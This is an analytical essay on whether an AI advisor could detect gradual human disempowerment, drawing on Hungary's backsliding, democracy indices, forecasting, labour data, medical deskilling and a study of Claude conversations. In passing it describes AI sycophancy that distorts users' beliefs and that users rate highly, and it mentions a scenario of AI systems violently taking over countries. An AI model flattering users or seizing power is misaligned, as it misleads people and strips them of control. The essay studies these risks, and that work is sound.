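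Choosing between policies may require only a comparison of their outcomes. Suppose an advisor forecasts that people will keep 40 percent of their present influence under one plan for the civil service and 55 percent under another, with a standard error of 25 points on each figure. Both forecasts are poor, but if most of the uncertainty is about things that would affect both plans alike, such as the speed of AI progress, the errors largely cancel out in the comparison. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the second plan has about a 91 percent chance of preserving more influence, compared with 66 percent if they are unrelated. This is a strong point in favour of Greenblatt's proposal, which involves comparing where different ways of governing would lead.

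Comparing plans this way works only if the advisor gets the direction of their effects right. Davidson and Kulveit would expect different results from a plan that relies on protecting people's ownership of capital. An advisor with the wrong model might confidently recommend the worse plan, even if the uncertainty shared by both plans cancels out as it does in the example.

An advisor may not need to see very far ahead. If it updates its forecast every year and people need eight years to respond, its accuracy eight to ten years ahead matters most. At ten years, even Tetlock's hurried participants clearly beat the base rate on both subjects. Advisors that forecast better than they did could be quite useful at that range, at least for slow changes that resemble past ones.

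Forecasts of social change would be least useful for decisions that people can't revisit. If a legislature hands benefit claims to an AI system because of a poor ten-year forecast, it can correct the mistake when a better forecast arrives, provided it can still take the work back. If it also disbands the only department that knows how to do the work, it is relying on the original forecast for as long as people will need that department.

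## How well have observers recognized slow losses of political power?

No state has yet handed most of its work to AI, but people have often lost political power slowly to other people. The best-documented cases are recent episodes of democratic backsliding, in which an elected government weakens the institutions that keep it in check, such as courts, election officials and the press. Political scientists study backsliding full-time and have plenty of data, so their record of recognizing it gives some idea of how well an attentive observer can do.

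### Hungary after 2010

Kim Lane Scheppele, a Princeton sociologist, treats Hungary as the archetypal case of autocratic legalism in *Autocratic Legalism* (2018). In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 68 percent of the seats in parliament with 53 percent of the vote. A single two-thirds vote could change the constitution, so Fidesz could lawfully pass almost anything. It soon halved the number of seats, which meant redrawing every electoral district. It changed parliamentary procedure so that opposition members couldn't speak on the floor or propose amendments, and it adopted a new constitution that no other party supported.

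Orbán also added judges to the constitutional court, while giving the court a new duty to hear complaints from individuals. Critics couldn't easily tell whether he was packing the court or helping it handle more cases. Fidesz then lowered the retirement age for judges. The most senior judges ran the lower courts, so this vacated nearly half of the court presidencies at once. Loyalists took over the prosecutor's office, the tax authority and the election commission, often with terms long enough to outlast the government that appointed them. Fidesz won again in 2014 under election rules it had written.

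In *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013), Scheppele called the system Fidesz built in Hungary a Frankenstate. Like Frankenstein's monster, it was made of ordinary parts, and the harm came from how Fidesz had combined them. Anyone defending a particular rule could name a healthy democracy that had it, so a reviewer who checked each rule separately would have approved them all.

Scheppele, in *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order*, traces two parts of Hungary's election law to Germany and Italy. German law lets electoral districts deviate in size by up to 25 percent, although the Venice Commission, a European advisory body on constitutions, recommends no more than 10. This does little harm in Germany, where half the members of parliament come from party lists and the formula for list seats restores each party's proportional share. Hungary adopted the German limit but took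 its list formula from Italy, where the winner gets a bonus.

As a hypothetical example, take a parliament with 100 district seats and 100 list seats. The largest party has 45 percent of the vote and wins 60 districts if they are equal in size, or 75 if they are unequal in its favour. Suppose the bonus formula gives it 60 list seats. Its total is then:

| Formula for list seats | Equal districts | Unequal districts |
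|---|---|---|
| Restores proportional shares | 90 | 90 |
| Gives the winner a bonus | 120 | 135 |

Unequal districts alone add no seats and the bonus alone adds 30, but together they add 45, which takes the party past the 134 it needs for a two-thirds majority. An observer therefore can't find the total effect by adding up the separate effects, as they could in the puzzle of harmless steps, where each step did a small part of the damage. Someone who studied unequal districts in Germany would correctly conclude that they hardly matter there, but would be wrong to conclude the same about Hungary.

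AI could help a lot with election law, because an advisor can calculate the seats each party would win under every combination of rules. Ten rules with two versions each give only 1,024 combinations. It's harder to calculate what happens when a government controls both the courts and the broadcasters. Delegating several tasks to AI can also create risks in combination. A ministry might safely let AI draft regulations that its lawyers check, or let AI check regulations that its lawyers draft. If AI does both, the regulations may take effect without a person reading them closely.

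### Who warned, and what could still be undone

Warnings about Hungary came early. The Venice Commission criticised the new constitution in June 2011, partly because Fidesz had excluded the opposition from drafting it, according to Eurozine's *Towards an illiberal democracy*. The constitutional court still had some independence then, because Fidesz took three years to capture it. Scheppele's Frankenstate article appeared in October 2013, before the election under the new rules. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates democracies, moved Hungary out of its "consolidated" category in 2015, the first time it had done this to any country. Lawyers who read the texts therefore objected about a year after Fidesz took power, while Freedom House, which rated the whole system, took about five years to reclassify the country.

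In Hungary, failure to recognize the loss of political power doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to stopping it. In 2011 parliament could still have reversed nearly all the changes, but only Fidesz had the votes, and it could amend the constitution if a court struck down a law. European institutions tried and failed to stop the process.

Observers were less sure how it would end. *Autocratic Legalism* warned that voters would find such leaders "impossible to remove" once they had destroyed the constitutional system. But it also acknowledged that nobody had a detailed map of how these experiments end, and it rated Poland's chances of recovery above Hungary's. In April 2026, after sixteen years, Hungarians voted Orbán out. Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza, won 71 percent of the seats. (Rules that reward the largest party can help a challenger too, once the challenger is the largest.)

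Undoing Orbán's system may take much longer than winning the election did. Carothers (2026) reports in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* that Magyar's government has closed an office that Fidesz used to intimidate independent organisations, and has set up an agency to recover stolen public assets. According to OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), the government has also retroactively limited prime ministers to eight years in office, which bars Orbán from returning. Szijarto (2026) asks in *Will Hungary's Liberation From Orbán Lead to Lasting Democratization?* whether Magyar will also restore the checks that would restrain his own supermajority.

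Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, points out that a new leader has no replacement judiciary to bring in. She cites a study in which nearly 70 percent of 102 attempts to reverse a slide into autocracy between 1900 and 2023 produced a democracy. But a second study found that 90 percent of the democracies that recovered in the last thirty years suffered a new autocratic episode within five years. A country can therefore still be able to remove its government long after a lasting recovery has become unlikely. Carolina Plescia, quoted in Rudolphina's *Democracy Report 2026*, says early action is the most important factor in reversing backsliding.

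Hungary is only weak evidence that experts can reliably recognize a slow loss of political power. The case is famous because the warnings were right. To judge how reliable such warnings are, we would also have to count the times equally serious experts warned about a reform that turned out to be harmless.

### Experts who disagree about the world

Experts broadly agree about Hungary but disagree about whether democracy is declining worldwide. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) asks thousands of country experts, usually five or more per question, to rate specific features of politics, such as censorship. Its scores fell during the 2010s. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) looked for the same decline in indicators that need little judgment and found hardly any.

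Little and Meng reason that leaders pack courts or control the media mostly to stay in power, so their efforts should show up in election results. But ruling parties have lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who had reached a term limit seriously tried to evade it in 60 of 234 cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend. Governments have jailed more journalists since the early 2000s, but killings of journalists have fallen since about 2008.

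They suspect that the experts have changed along with the world. If heavy news coverage of backsliding makes all of them somewhat stricter, then

change in average score = real change + change in shared bias

and the scores alone can't separate the two terms. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for individual experts who are unusually harsh or lenient, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay constant over time. Little and Meng accept that Hungary and Venezuela have backslid, and they can't rule out that democracy is declining in ways that only judgment can detect. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* is sympathetic to them and suggests another source of gloom, which is that disappointed observers mistook the end of democracy's expansion for a decline.

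Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues replied for V-Dem in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that general pessimism should lower scores nearly everywhere. They pointed out that between 2012 and 2022, scores clearly fell in only 32 countries, rose in 11, and showed no significant change in more than 100. This is good evidence against a uniform bias, but not against one that mainly affects countries in the news.

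They also checked whether experts had lowered their own earlier ratings. Fewer than 1.4 percent had changed their scores on any question, and those who had didn't lean towards pessimism. This check is less convincing, because an expert whose standards have shifted may never reconsider the old ratings. Ratings fell most often on censorship, freedom of expression and the repression of civil society, and least often on elections. This could be because leaders have learned not to interfere with elections, or because bias affects the questions that need the most judgment.

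Their criticism of the objective indicators is stronger. Any country with minimally competitive elections gets the top score on several of them, so a government can do a lot of damage before its scores fall. Much of the data is also missing. In Little and Meng's combined index of twelve indicators, 43 percent of the yearly country records lack at least a quarter of the indicators. Leaders can also learn which actions observers count and avoid them, which makes an objective indicator less accurate even if the way it is measured stays the same.

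Both studies predate the latest figures. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, count 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic and 18 that are becoming more democratic, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005. How far democracy has fallen depends on the weight each country gets:

| Weighting of V-Dem's liberal democracy index | Peak | Fall by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Every country equal | 2012 | 10% |
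| By population | 2003 | 30% |
| By size of economy | 2000 | over 36% |

When every country counts equally, the fall has been statistically significant only since 2020, eight years after the peak. Which row to use depends on whether one cares about the typical country, the typical person or where economic power lies, so more expert ratings wouldn't settle the choice.

The tone varies even within V-Dem. Nord and colleagues ask in their subtitle whether the democratic era is unravelling. V-Dem's steering committee, presenting the same data, notes that most countries are about as democratic as they were in 2015. The two are compatible, but a government that asked for one sentence of advice could get a very different impression from each.

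So trained observers with millions of data points can disagree about whether a decline is under way, and scarce information is only part of the reason. An AI advisor could reduce the problem of changing standards by removing names and dates from the evidence, then rating every country and year again with one fixed model. The model might still recognise a famous case, and a fixed standard can be consistently wrong, but this would be a much better check than waiting to see whether experts correct themselves.

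### A crowd that forecasts threats

Metaculus' U.S. Democracy Threat Index uses forecasts of concrete events instead of ratings. *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, describes 153 questions, while Metaculus listed 40 in July. One question asked whether a party would keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election in 2026, and 86 forecasters together put the chance at 3.5 percent. Each probability is the median of the forecasts, with more weight on recent ones, and the index rises when the probabilities rise.

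This lets the index reflect danger before anything has happened. Nobody has cancelled an American election, so a record of past events would look the same whether the chance of a cancellation was 10 percent or 50. The forecast level for 2027–28 peaked at 47 percent in late 2025, then fell to 39 percent and stayed there. The blogger thinks that trouble-free special elections and a grand jury's refusal to indict one of President Trump's opponents may have reassured forecasters.

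V-Dem's experts gave the United States its largest one-year fall on record in 2025, from 0.75 to 0.57 (likely range 0.51 to 0.62) on the liberal democracy index. The forecasters were predicting a later period, so this fall doesn't contradict them. V-Dem rates elections only in the years when a country holds them, so the 2025 US score still relied on the 2024 election.

The index's history is less informative than its forecasts. Its authors wrote the questions in 2025 and then checked how many of the events had happened in earlier years. They may have preferred new threats to old ones, which would make the past look safer than it was. The choice of questions can be biased in other ways. Bright Line Watch, which selected them, included bribes paid through cryptocurrency, a method the blogger associates with only one party so far. A fixed list is harder to slant later, but people will find methods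 it doesn't cover.

Such an index could easily miss a slow loss. Forecasters asked every year whether Orbán would cancel the next election could have correctly answered no for sixteen years. A question about whether he would violate the constitution would have missed that he could rewrite it. Better questions would be about what institutions still do, such as whether the constitutional court will rule against the government on an important matter next year.

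The median can also hide a well-informed minority. If 45 forecasters give an event a 3 percent chance and 41 give it 60 percent, the unweighted median is 3 percent. Using the median protects the index against coordinated distortion, but nearly half the forecasters could see a danger without changing the median.

### Kings and landowners

In the debate over disempowerment, Duvenaud and Kulveit both use monarchs as a historical example. Kulveit cites the British king, whose influence is now only nominal. Duvenaud asked Wiblin how kings who once owned everything and held absolute power could become figureheads with very little room to manoeuvre.

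A commenter under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argued that there was nothing subtle about how British kings lost power. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed, and James II tried again and was deposed. The American colonies broke away in a war, and the French executed Louis XVI. According to the commenter, British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully only after seeing what happened to kings who refused. The commenter thought the equivalent would be AI systems violently taking over some countries and the others then surrendering without a fight, which is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

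The reply seems right that these kings are poor evidence that power can be lost without anyone noticing. Charles I could see without an advisor's help that Parliament wanted his power. But the last stage was still a peaceful transfer through ordinary politics, and an observer who began watching then could have missed the threat behind it.

Another commenter pointed out that medieval kings were never as powerful as they claimed. They depended on nobles, who valued the royal court as a place to settle disputes and could remove a king who became too unpopular. Someone who measured from a king's formal powers would overstate how much power later kings had lost. An advisor could make the same mistake about today's voters by assuming they have all the influence a constitution gives them.

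Duvenaud's other example, the English aristocracy, fits gradual disempowerment better. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections. They could see industry growing and often knew the entrepreneurs, but they mostly didn't share in the new wealth. As Duvenaud understands it, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. They declined without being overthrown, and information alone wasn't enough to prevent it. Duvenaud offers this as an illustration, without figures, so it can't show how early an aristocrat could have known or whether any of them recognised the decline in time.

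The example bears on Davidson's argument that people will keep power because they own capital. The aristocrats owned capital too, but mostly the kind that was losing importance. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in leading AI companies that were still private. Others replied that this restriction applies at least as strictly to AI systems, so it would concentrate wealth among well-placed people without giving any to AI. Unlike an aristocrat, a person with a good AI advisor could also move money into new industries quickly, where the law allows.

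Kings and aristocrats lost power to other people, who could state their demands. Observers of Hungary also had someone to watch. Scheppele's main warning sign is a leader's sustained attack on the institutions that check him. Such leaders also copy one another. Egypt's government under Mohamed Morsi, for example, proposed lowering the retirement age for judges, as Hungary had, so anyone who knew the Hungarian case had a good idea of what to look for. Gradual disempowerment may have no such leader or precedent.

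Hungarians could also find out from a single election whether they still had the power to remove their government. An election might not reveal a loss of influence to AI, because voters could replace every minister and the new ones could still rely on the same systems for the same decisions.

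## What do current data on AI and human influence show?

By late 2026, an advisor could supplement election results with data on what people say to chatbots, whom companies hire, how they divide work between people and AI, and whether people can still do that work alone. None of these additional data directly measure influence over the economy, culture or the state, so an advisor would have to be careful about how much it concluded from each.

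### One week of conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) was the first large-scale attempt to measure disempowerment in real conversations with an AI system. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and Duvenaud was a coauthor. The team analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might lead them to believe that the forest is scrubland, which distorts their beliefs. It might pressure them into ranking economic growth above nature when that isn't their own view, which distorts their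 values. Or it might draft a letter that doesn't reflect their position, and they might send it to the planners anyway.

A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the study mostly measures the potential for distortion. One AI model screened out conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as coding help. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected is mild, while confirming a delusion is severe. For actions, asking "should I send this now?" is mild, while handing over many decisions in many parts of life is severe. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

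| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Values | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 3 percent for law and government and under 1 percent for software. Signs of actual distortion were rarer. Signs of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048 percent of all conversations, and signs of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. Those figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets sending a message may never go back and tell the chatbot.

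The severe rates are so low that small errors matter. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as having severe potential to distort beliefs, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the roughly 1,140 reported cases. The study also didn't link conversations by the same user, so these cases could have come from roughly 1,140 people or from a few hundred who kept coming back.

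An advisor could therefore report that severe cases were a small share of one product's conversations in one week. It couldn't conclude that people were keeping their influence, because Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment deliberately leaves out much of what matters for gradual disempowerment. They don't count lost skills as disempowering unless people need them to see the world accurately or act on their values. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS doesn't count as disempowered. A minister who lets an AI system make every decision might get a rating of "none" as long as the decisions fit the minister's values, even if the minister could no longer make different ones. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the loss Kulveit describes is more permanent and structural, and that it could happen with or without the kind they measured.

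### High ratings and a rising trend

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whether the distortion concerned beliefs, values or actions. Ratings were below average when people seemed to have acted on distorted values or sent messages that didn't reflect their own. This is partly because the classifier often identified such cases by expressions of regret. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings, so an advisor that relied on users' satisfaction would tend to overlook them.

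Training on people's preferences may not fix this. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, had it answer each one 32 times, and used a preference model to choose among the answers. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as the rest.

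Rated conversations also provided a longer record, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent.

This doesn't show that conversations in general became more disempowering, because people choose which conversations to rate. Suppose users rate 2,000 conversations in a month, of which 100 are potentially disempowering and 1,000 are complaints about simple chatbot errors. If a better model cuts those complaints to 400, the potentially disempowering share rises from 5 percent to 7.1 percent, although there are still only 100 such conversations.

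Changes in the users could also explain the increase. Signs of people in crisis became more common during the year too, perhaps because more people in crisis were using Claude or rating it, or because users had become more willing to talk about their troubles. A shift towards riskier topics explains only part of the increase, since the rate also rose within those topics. New models are another possible cause, because the increase roughly coincided with the releases of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was spread over several months.

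Anthropic reports that its newer models are less sycophantic, meaning less prone to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the truth. Since sycophantic agreement was the most common way Claude risked distorting beliefs, changes in the users or their ratings are a somewhat more likely explanation for that part of the rise, though Sharma and colleagues couldn't separate the causes.

Better data would be fairly easy to collect. Anthropic could rate a random sample of conversations every week and keep only the counts. Two samples of 1.5 million conversations would be enough to detect a change of about 14 percent in the rate of severe potential to distort beliefs, by the standard used earlier for trends (3.3 standard errors). Weekly samples would avoid the long detection delays of slow social statistics. Researchers would still need to follow the same consenting users over time to tell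 whether the users had changed or their conversations had.

### Who gets hired

Labour statistics cover far more people than data from one company's chatbot. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and compares employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026.

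Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample. Companies mostly hired fewer young workers rather than dismissing more of them.

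The gap shrinks a great deal in some comparisons. The next table compares the growth of young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations with its growth in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for other differences between the occupations:

| Adjusted for | Difference, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
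| Working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Adjusting for education halves the difference and leaves it less than two standard errors from zero. Exposed jobs are more likely to require a degree, so if graduates were struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, the unadjusted comparison would overstate AI's effect. But AI may be hurting young graduates because it is good at the kind of knowledge that degrees teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect being studied. No one, including an AI advisor, could tell from the payroll data alone which explanation is right.

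Brynjolfsson and colleagues list other reasons for caution. Exposed and unexposed jobs were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. Other evidence points toward AI. Exposed jobs had returned to about their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it to assist their own work. AI explains this pattern better than the alternatives do, but the researchers present their findings as descriptive, not as estimates of what AI caused.

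In *Generative AI*, a post published by the French central bank in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues also found that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI since the end of 2022. Fewer permanent contracts were ending too, and total employment at firms that reported intensive AI use didn't differ significantly from employment at other firms.

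French press coverage of this study differed. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, while Rahmoune (2026), in *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes*, wrote that AI had "destroyed" that many. Fewer hires don't necessarily mean fewer jobs. If a firm of 100 people hires 20 and loses 20 one year, then hires 12 and loses 12 the next, it makes eight fewer hires in the second year but still has 100 jobs. The firm has become harder to get into, though, which matters a lot to a 22-year-old.

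Mehdi and Frenette's Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that weren't. Growth was weaker for people under 30 and for people without degrees, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. The weaker growth for people without degrees is the opposite of what one would expect if AI were mainly displacing graduates. Mehdi and Frenette say that some of the trends began before AI was widely available, and they can't tell whether the newer ones come from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, population changes or trade disputes with the United States.

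Using a different measure, the Bank of Canada did find that unemployed people in occupations highly exposed to AI have had more trouble finding work than those in less exposed ones, though the rates at which people lose or leave their jobs have stayed about equal. But the bank dates the increase in unemployment risk for the highly exposed group from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found that the recent weakness in Canada's youth labour market was concentrated among teenagers, who are unlikely to be competing with AI for graduate jobs. Researchers who compared only young and older Canadians could therefore attribute to AI a problem that also affects summer jobs.

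So an advisor could say with some confidence that young people are finding it harder to enter occupations exposed to AI in the United States and France, and that there is no sign of mass displacement. It couldn't say how much of that difficulty is due to AI. Asking employers might not help much, since the French Treasury, DG Trésor, notes that companies sometimes blame AI for redundancies they make for other reasons.

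Even conclusive data on jobs would show only part of how human influence is changing. Pensioners can be a powerful group of voters without having jobs, and workers in a dictatorship may have very little say even if all of them are employed. Employment matters to the argument for gradual disempowerment because people who do necessary work can bargain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the change for young workers in jobs exposed to AI in employment and not in base pay, which one might expect to fall behind if these workers were losing bargaining power.

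The decline in junior hiring may matter more for the future, because today's juniors would have the experience in ten years to check an AI system's work or take it over themselves. A company that stops training juniors to replace its senior staff can still look fully staffed for years.

### From doing the work to supervising it

*Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (EconoTimes, October 2026) discusses the gradual disempowerment argument alongside a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study, *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), covers more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025.

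Armstrong and Shah found that where companies deployed generative AI, people did less of the work themselves and supervised the AI more. Lawyers reviewed clauses that AI had found or drafted, and doctors checked notes that AI had written from recordings of appointments. Some tools let novices do work that used to need experience, while others were usable only by people who already knew the work. At one drug company, for example, a novice couldn't rely on AI to assemble an application for approval because they couldn't tell whether its output was right.

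The study didn't find significant layoffs or major changes in how the companies were organised. Armstrong and Shah point out that this is weak evidence about what comes next, because they studied large, established firms that change slowly, and a new company could organise itself around AI from the start. AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, also arrived near the end of the research. Software teams were hiring fewer juniors, but it was unclear whether AI had already reduced the need for them or companies expected it to. Customer service job postings had begun to fall a year before ChatGPT came out.

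For an advisor, the shift to supervision is more important than the absence of layoffs. A "supervisor" could be a lawyer who rewrites half of what the AI produces, or one who approves everything because there are too many documents to review. Both would look the same in employment figures. According to EconoTimes, an August 2026 position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi described two ways supervision can become a formality. People who have to approve an AI agent's actions repeatedly may stop paying attention, and prolonged automation may erode the skills they need to judge those actions.

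Organizations also sometimes delegate work to AI without making a decision that could be recorded. Many companies in the study got AI features because a supplier added them to software the company already used, so neither managers nor workers chose whether to adopt them. If a ministry's software starts ranking cases after an update, there may be no new contract for an advisor to find.

Surveys of AI adoption can't fill this gap because, like the existing adoption trackers, they show how far AI has spread but not whether people still direct it. Genre and Parpais surveyed about 7,000 French firms in early 2026, and two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees said they used generative AI, mainly in support functions. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* cites a Statistics Canada finding that almost 90 percent of Canadian firms that had adopted AI reported no change in employment.

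### Skills that fade out of sight

It is easier to measure whether supervisors could still do the work themselves, at least in medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The study covered only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the system, in the three months before and after its introduction.

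Before the clinics had AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. After the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without it. That is a drop of 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. All 19 doctors were experienced, so the drop wasn't due to beginners failing to learn.

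The study wasn't a randomised trial of exposure to AI, so the fall may have other causes. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier. The study covers one task in one country, and three months is too short to show whether the loss would grow, level off or disappear with practice. The result is a good reason to look for the same effect elsewhere, but it doesn't show that every profession loses skill at this speed.

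An individual doctor would have had little chance of noticing the loss. Each doctor performed an average of 42 of these colonoscopies in the first period and 34 in the second, so the standard error of the change in one doctor's rate would be about 10 percentage points, which is larger than the drop itself. The drop became visible only when the results of all 19 doctors were combined. Figures from colonoscopies with AI assistance wouldn't have shown it either, because the system could make up for what the doctors missed.

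Nobody could have known that 22.4 percent was a decline if the clinics hadn't recorded how well doctors did before AI arrived. Most professions don't have a comparable record. Few town halls, for example, have measured how well their staff can write a budget without help.

Evidence from other kinds of work is thinner. Armstrong and Shah cite an experiment in which undergraduates did a research task using ChatGPT, a search engine or only their own memory. Those who used ChatGPT had far less brain activity and remembered less of what they produced. This suggests they were learning less, but it doesn't show that they lost any existing skill. A person can also forget how they wrote one report and still be able to write another.

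Losing these skills is not the same as losing influence. A doctor who depends on AI to find adenomas still decides what to do about them. Lost skills matter most when people need them to reject an AI system's proposals or to run things without the system, so an advisor should probably start with those skills.

### Could today's models recognise a cumulative loss?

*Who's in Charge?* is a small test of whether AI can recognise disempowerment, since Opus 4.5 did the rating. Over 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is easy to achieve on a scale with only four levels. Fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations is severe for any of the three distortions, so a program that always answered "mild" for them would be within one level more than 99.9 percent of the time. Sharma and colleagues may have tested Opus 4.5 on a set with many more severe cases, which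 would make the result more meaningful.

A high score on single conversations also wouldn't show that a model can recognise a loss that builds up over years, as in the earlier example of 200 small delegations. Sharma and colleagues recommend studying many conversations by the same user for a similar reason. They also cite HumanAgencyBench, which tests how often AI assistants' answers support people's agency. Neither test measures whether a model can look through a long record and notice that people have lost control of an institution.

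Researchers could build such a test by writing ten years of minutes, contracts, staff lists and error reports for 200 fictional agencies. In half of them, people would gradually lose the ability to change what the AI systems decide. In the other half, people would delegate just as much but keep that ability, so that a model couldn't score well by treating every use of AI as a danger. No single document should reveal which group an agency belongs to. The researchers would then show each model the records one month at a time and note when it first warned and how often it raised false alarms.

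The wording of the question also matters, because a model told to look for disempowerment will search for it, whereas an official is more likely to ask whether to renew a contract. Researchers could ask the direct question in half the runs and the ordinary one in the other half. If models found disempowerment only when asked directly, that would suggest they can recognize it but wouldn't do so when giving everyday advice.

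Real data would usefully supplement fictional records, whose writers decide what a loss looks like and may leave the same clues every time. A researcher could give a model the clinics' monthly figures with the names and dates removed, mix in figures from clinics where doctors' skills had held steady, and ask what had changed. Historical cases such as Hungary would be less suitable because any current model's training data already includes the outcome.

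The test should also include pairs of agencies with identical records where people have lost control in only one, as could happen with the town council's budgets. A confident verdict on either agency would be a mistake, and the best answer would be to ask for a drill without AI.

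## How sure must an advisor be before it warns?

How sure an advisor must be before it warns depends on what it asks people to do and how much they stand to lose. It can reasonably ask for a drill on slight evidence, because a drill takes little time or money. It would need stronger evidence to tell a government to keep a whole department that no longer has any work.

Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, use Aesop's fable to explain a rule from weather forecasting. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would avert a loss *L* that otherwise happens with probability *p*. The precaution costs *C* for certain, while doing nothing costs *pL* on average, so the precaution is worth taking when

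*p* > *C*/*L*

In the fable, six villagers each give up an hour's work worth $10 to save three sheep worth $200 each. The cost of responding is $60 and the possible loss is $600, so *C*/*L* is 60/600 and the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent. As many as 90 percent of his alarms could then be false even if he did his job well, but the villagers stopped believing him after two or three false alarms.

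If losing control of an institution would be 50 times as bad as taking a precaution that prevents it, an advisor should warn when the probability of the loss is above 2 percent. The advisor can therefore warn even if it thinks the loss is unlikely, and judging whether the probability is above 2 percent is much easier than giving a date or an exact probability. The threshold depends on how much people value their influence. For someone who considers the loss only 5 times as bad as the precaution, the threshold is 20 percent. It also doubles if the precaution would work only half the time.

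### Irreversible losses and shrinking lead time

Irreversibility lowers the bar by making the loss larger. Suppose people lose 1 unit of welfare for each year they are without control of an institution. If they could regain control after five years, the loss is 5 units, and the bar for a precaution that does 1 unit of harm is 20 percent. If regaining control would take fifty years, the bar is 2 percent. Precautions can also do irreversible harm. A country that keeps AI out of its hospitals for ten years can later reverse the policy, but patients whom AI could have saved will already have died.

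The advisor could also wait for better evidence. Suppose one more year would settle whether the danger is real, and *q* is the chance that the precaution would still work by then. Waiting costs *p*(*qC* + (1 − *q*)*L*) on average, so acting now is better when

*p* > *C* / (*qC* + (1 − *q*)*L*)

With a cost of 1 and a loss of 50, the bar for acting now is:

| Chance that the precaution still works after a year | Bar for acting now |
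|---|---|
| 100% | No probability short of certainty |
| 99% | 67% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 0% | 2% |

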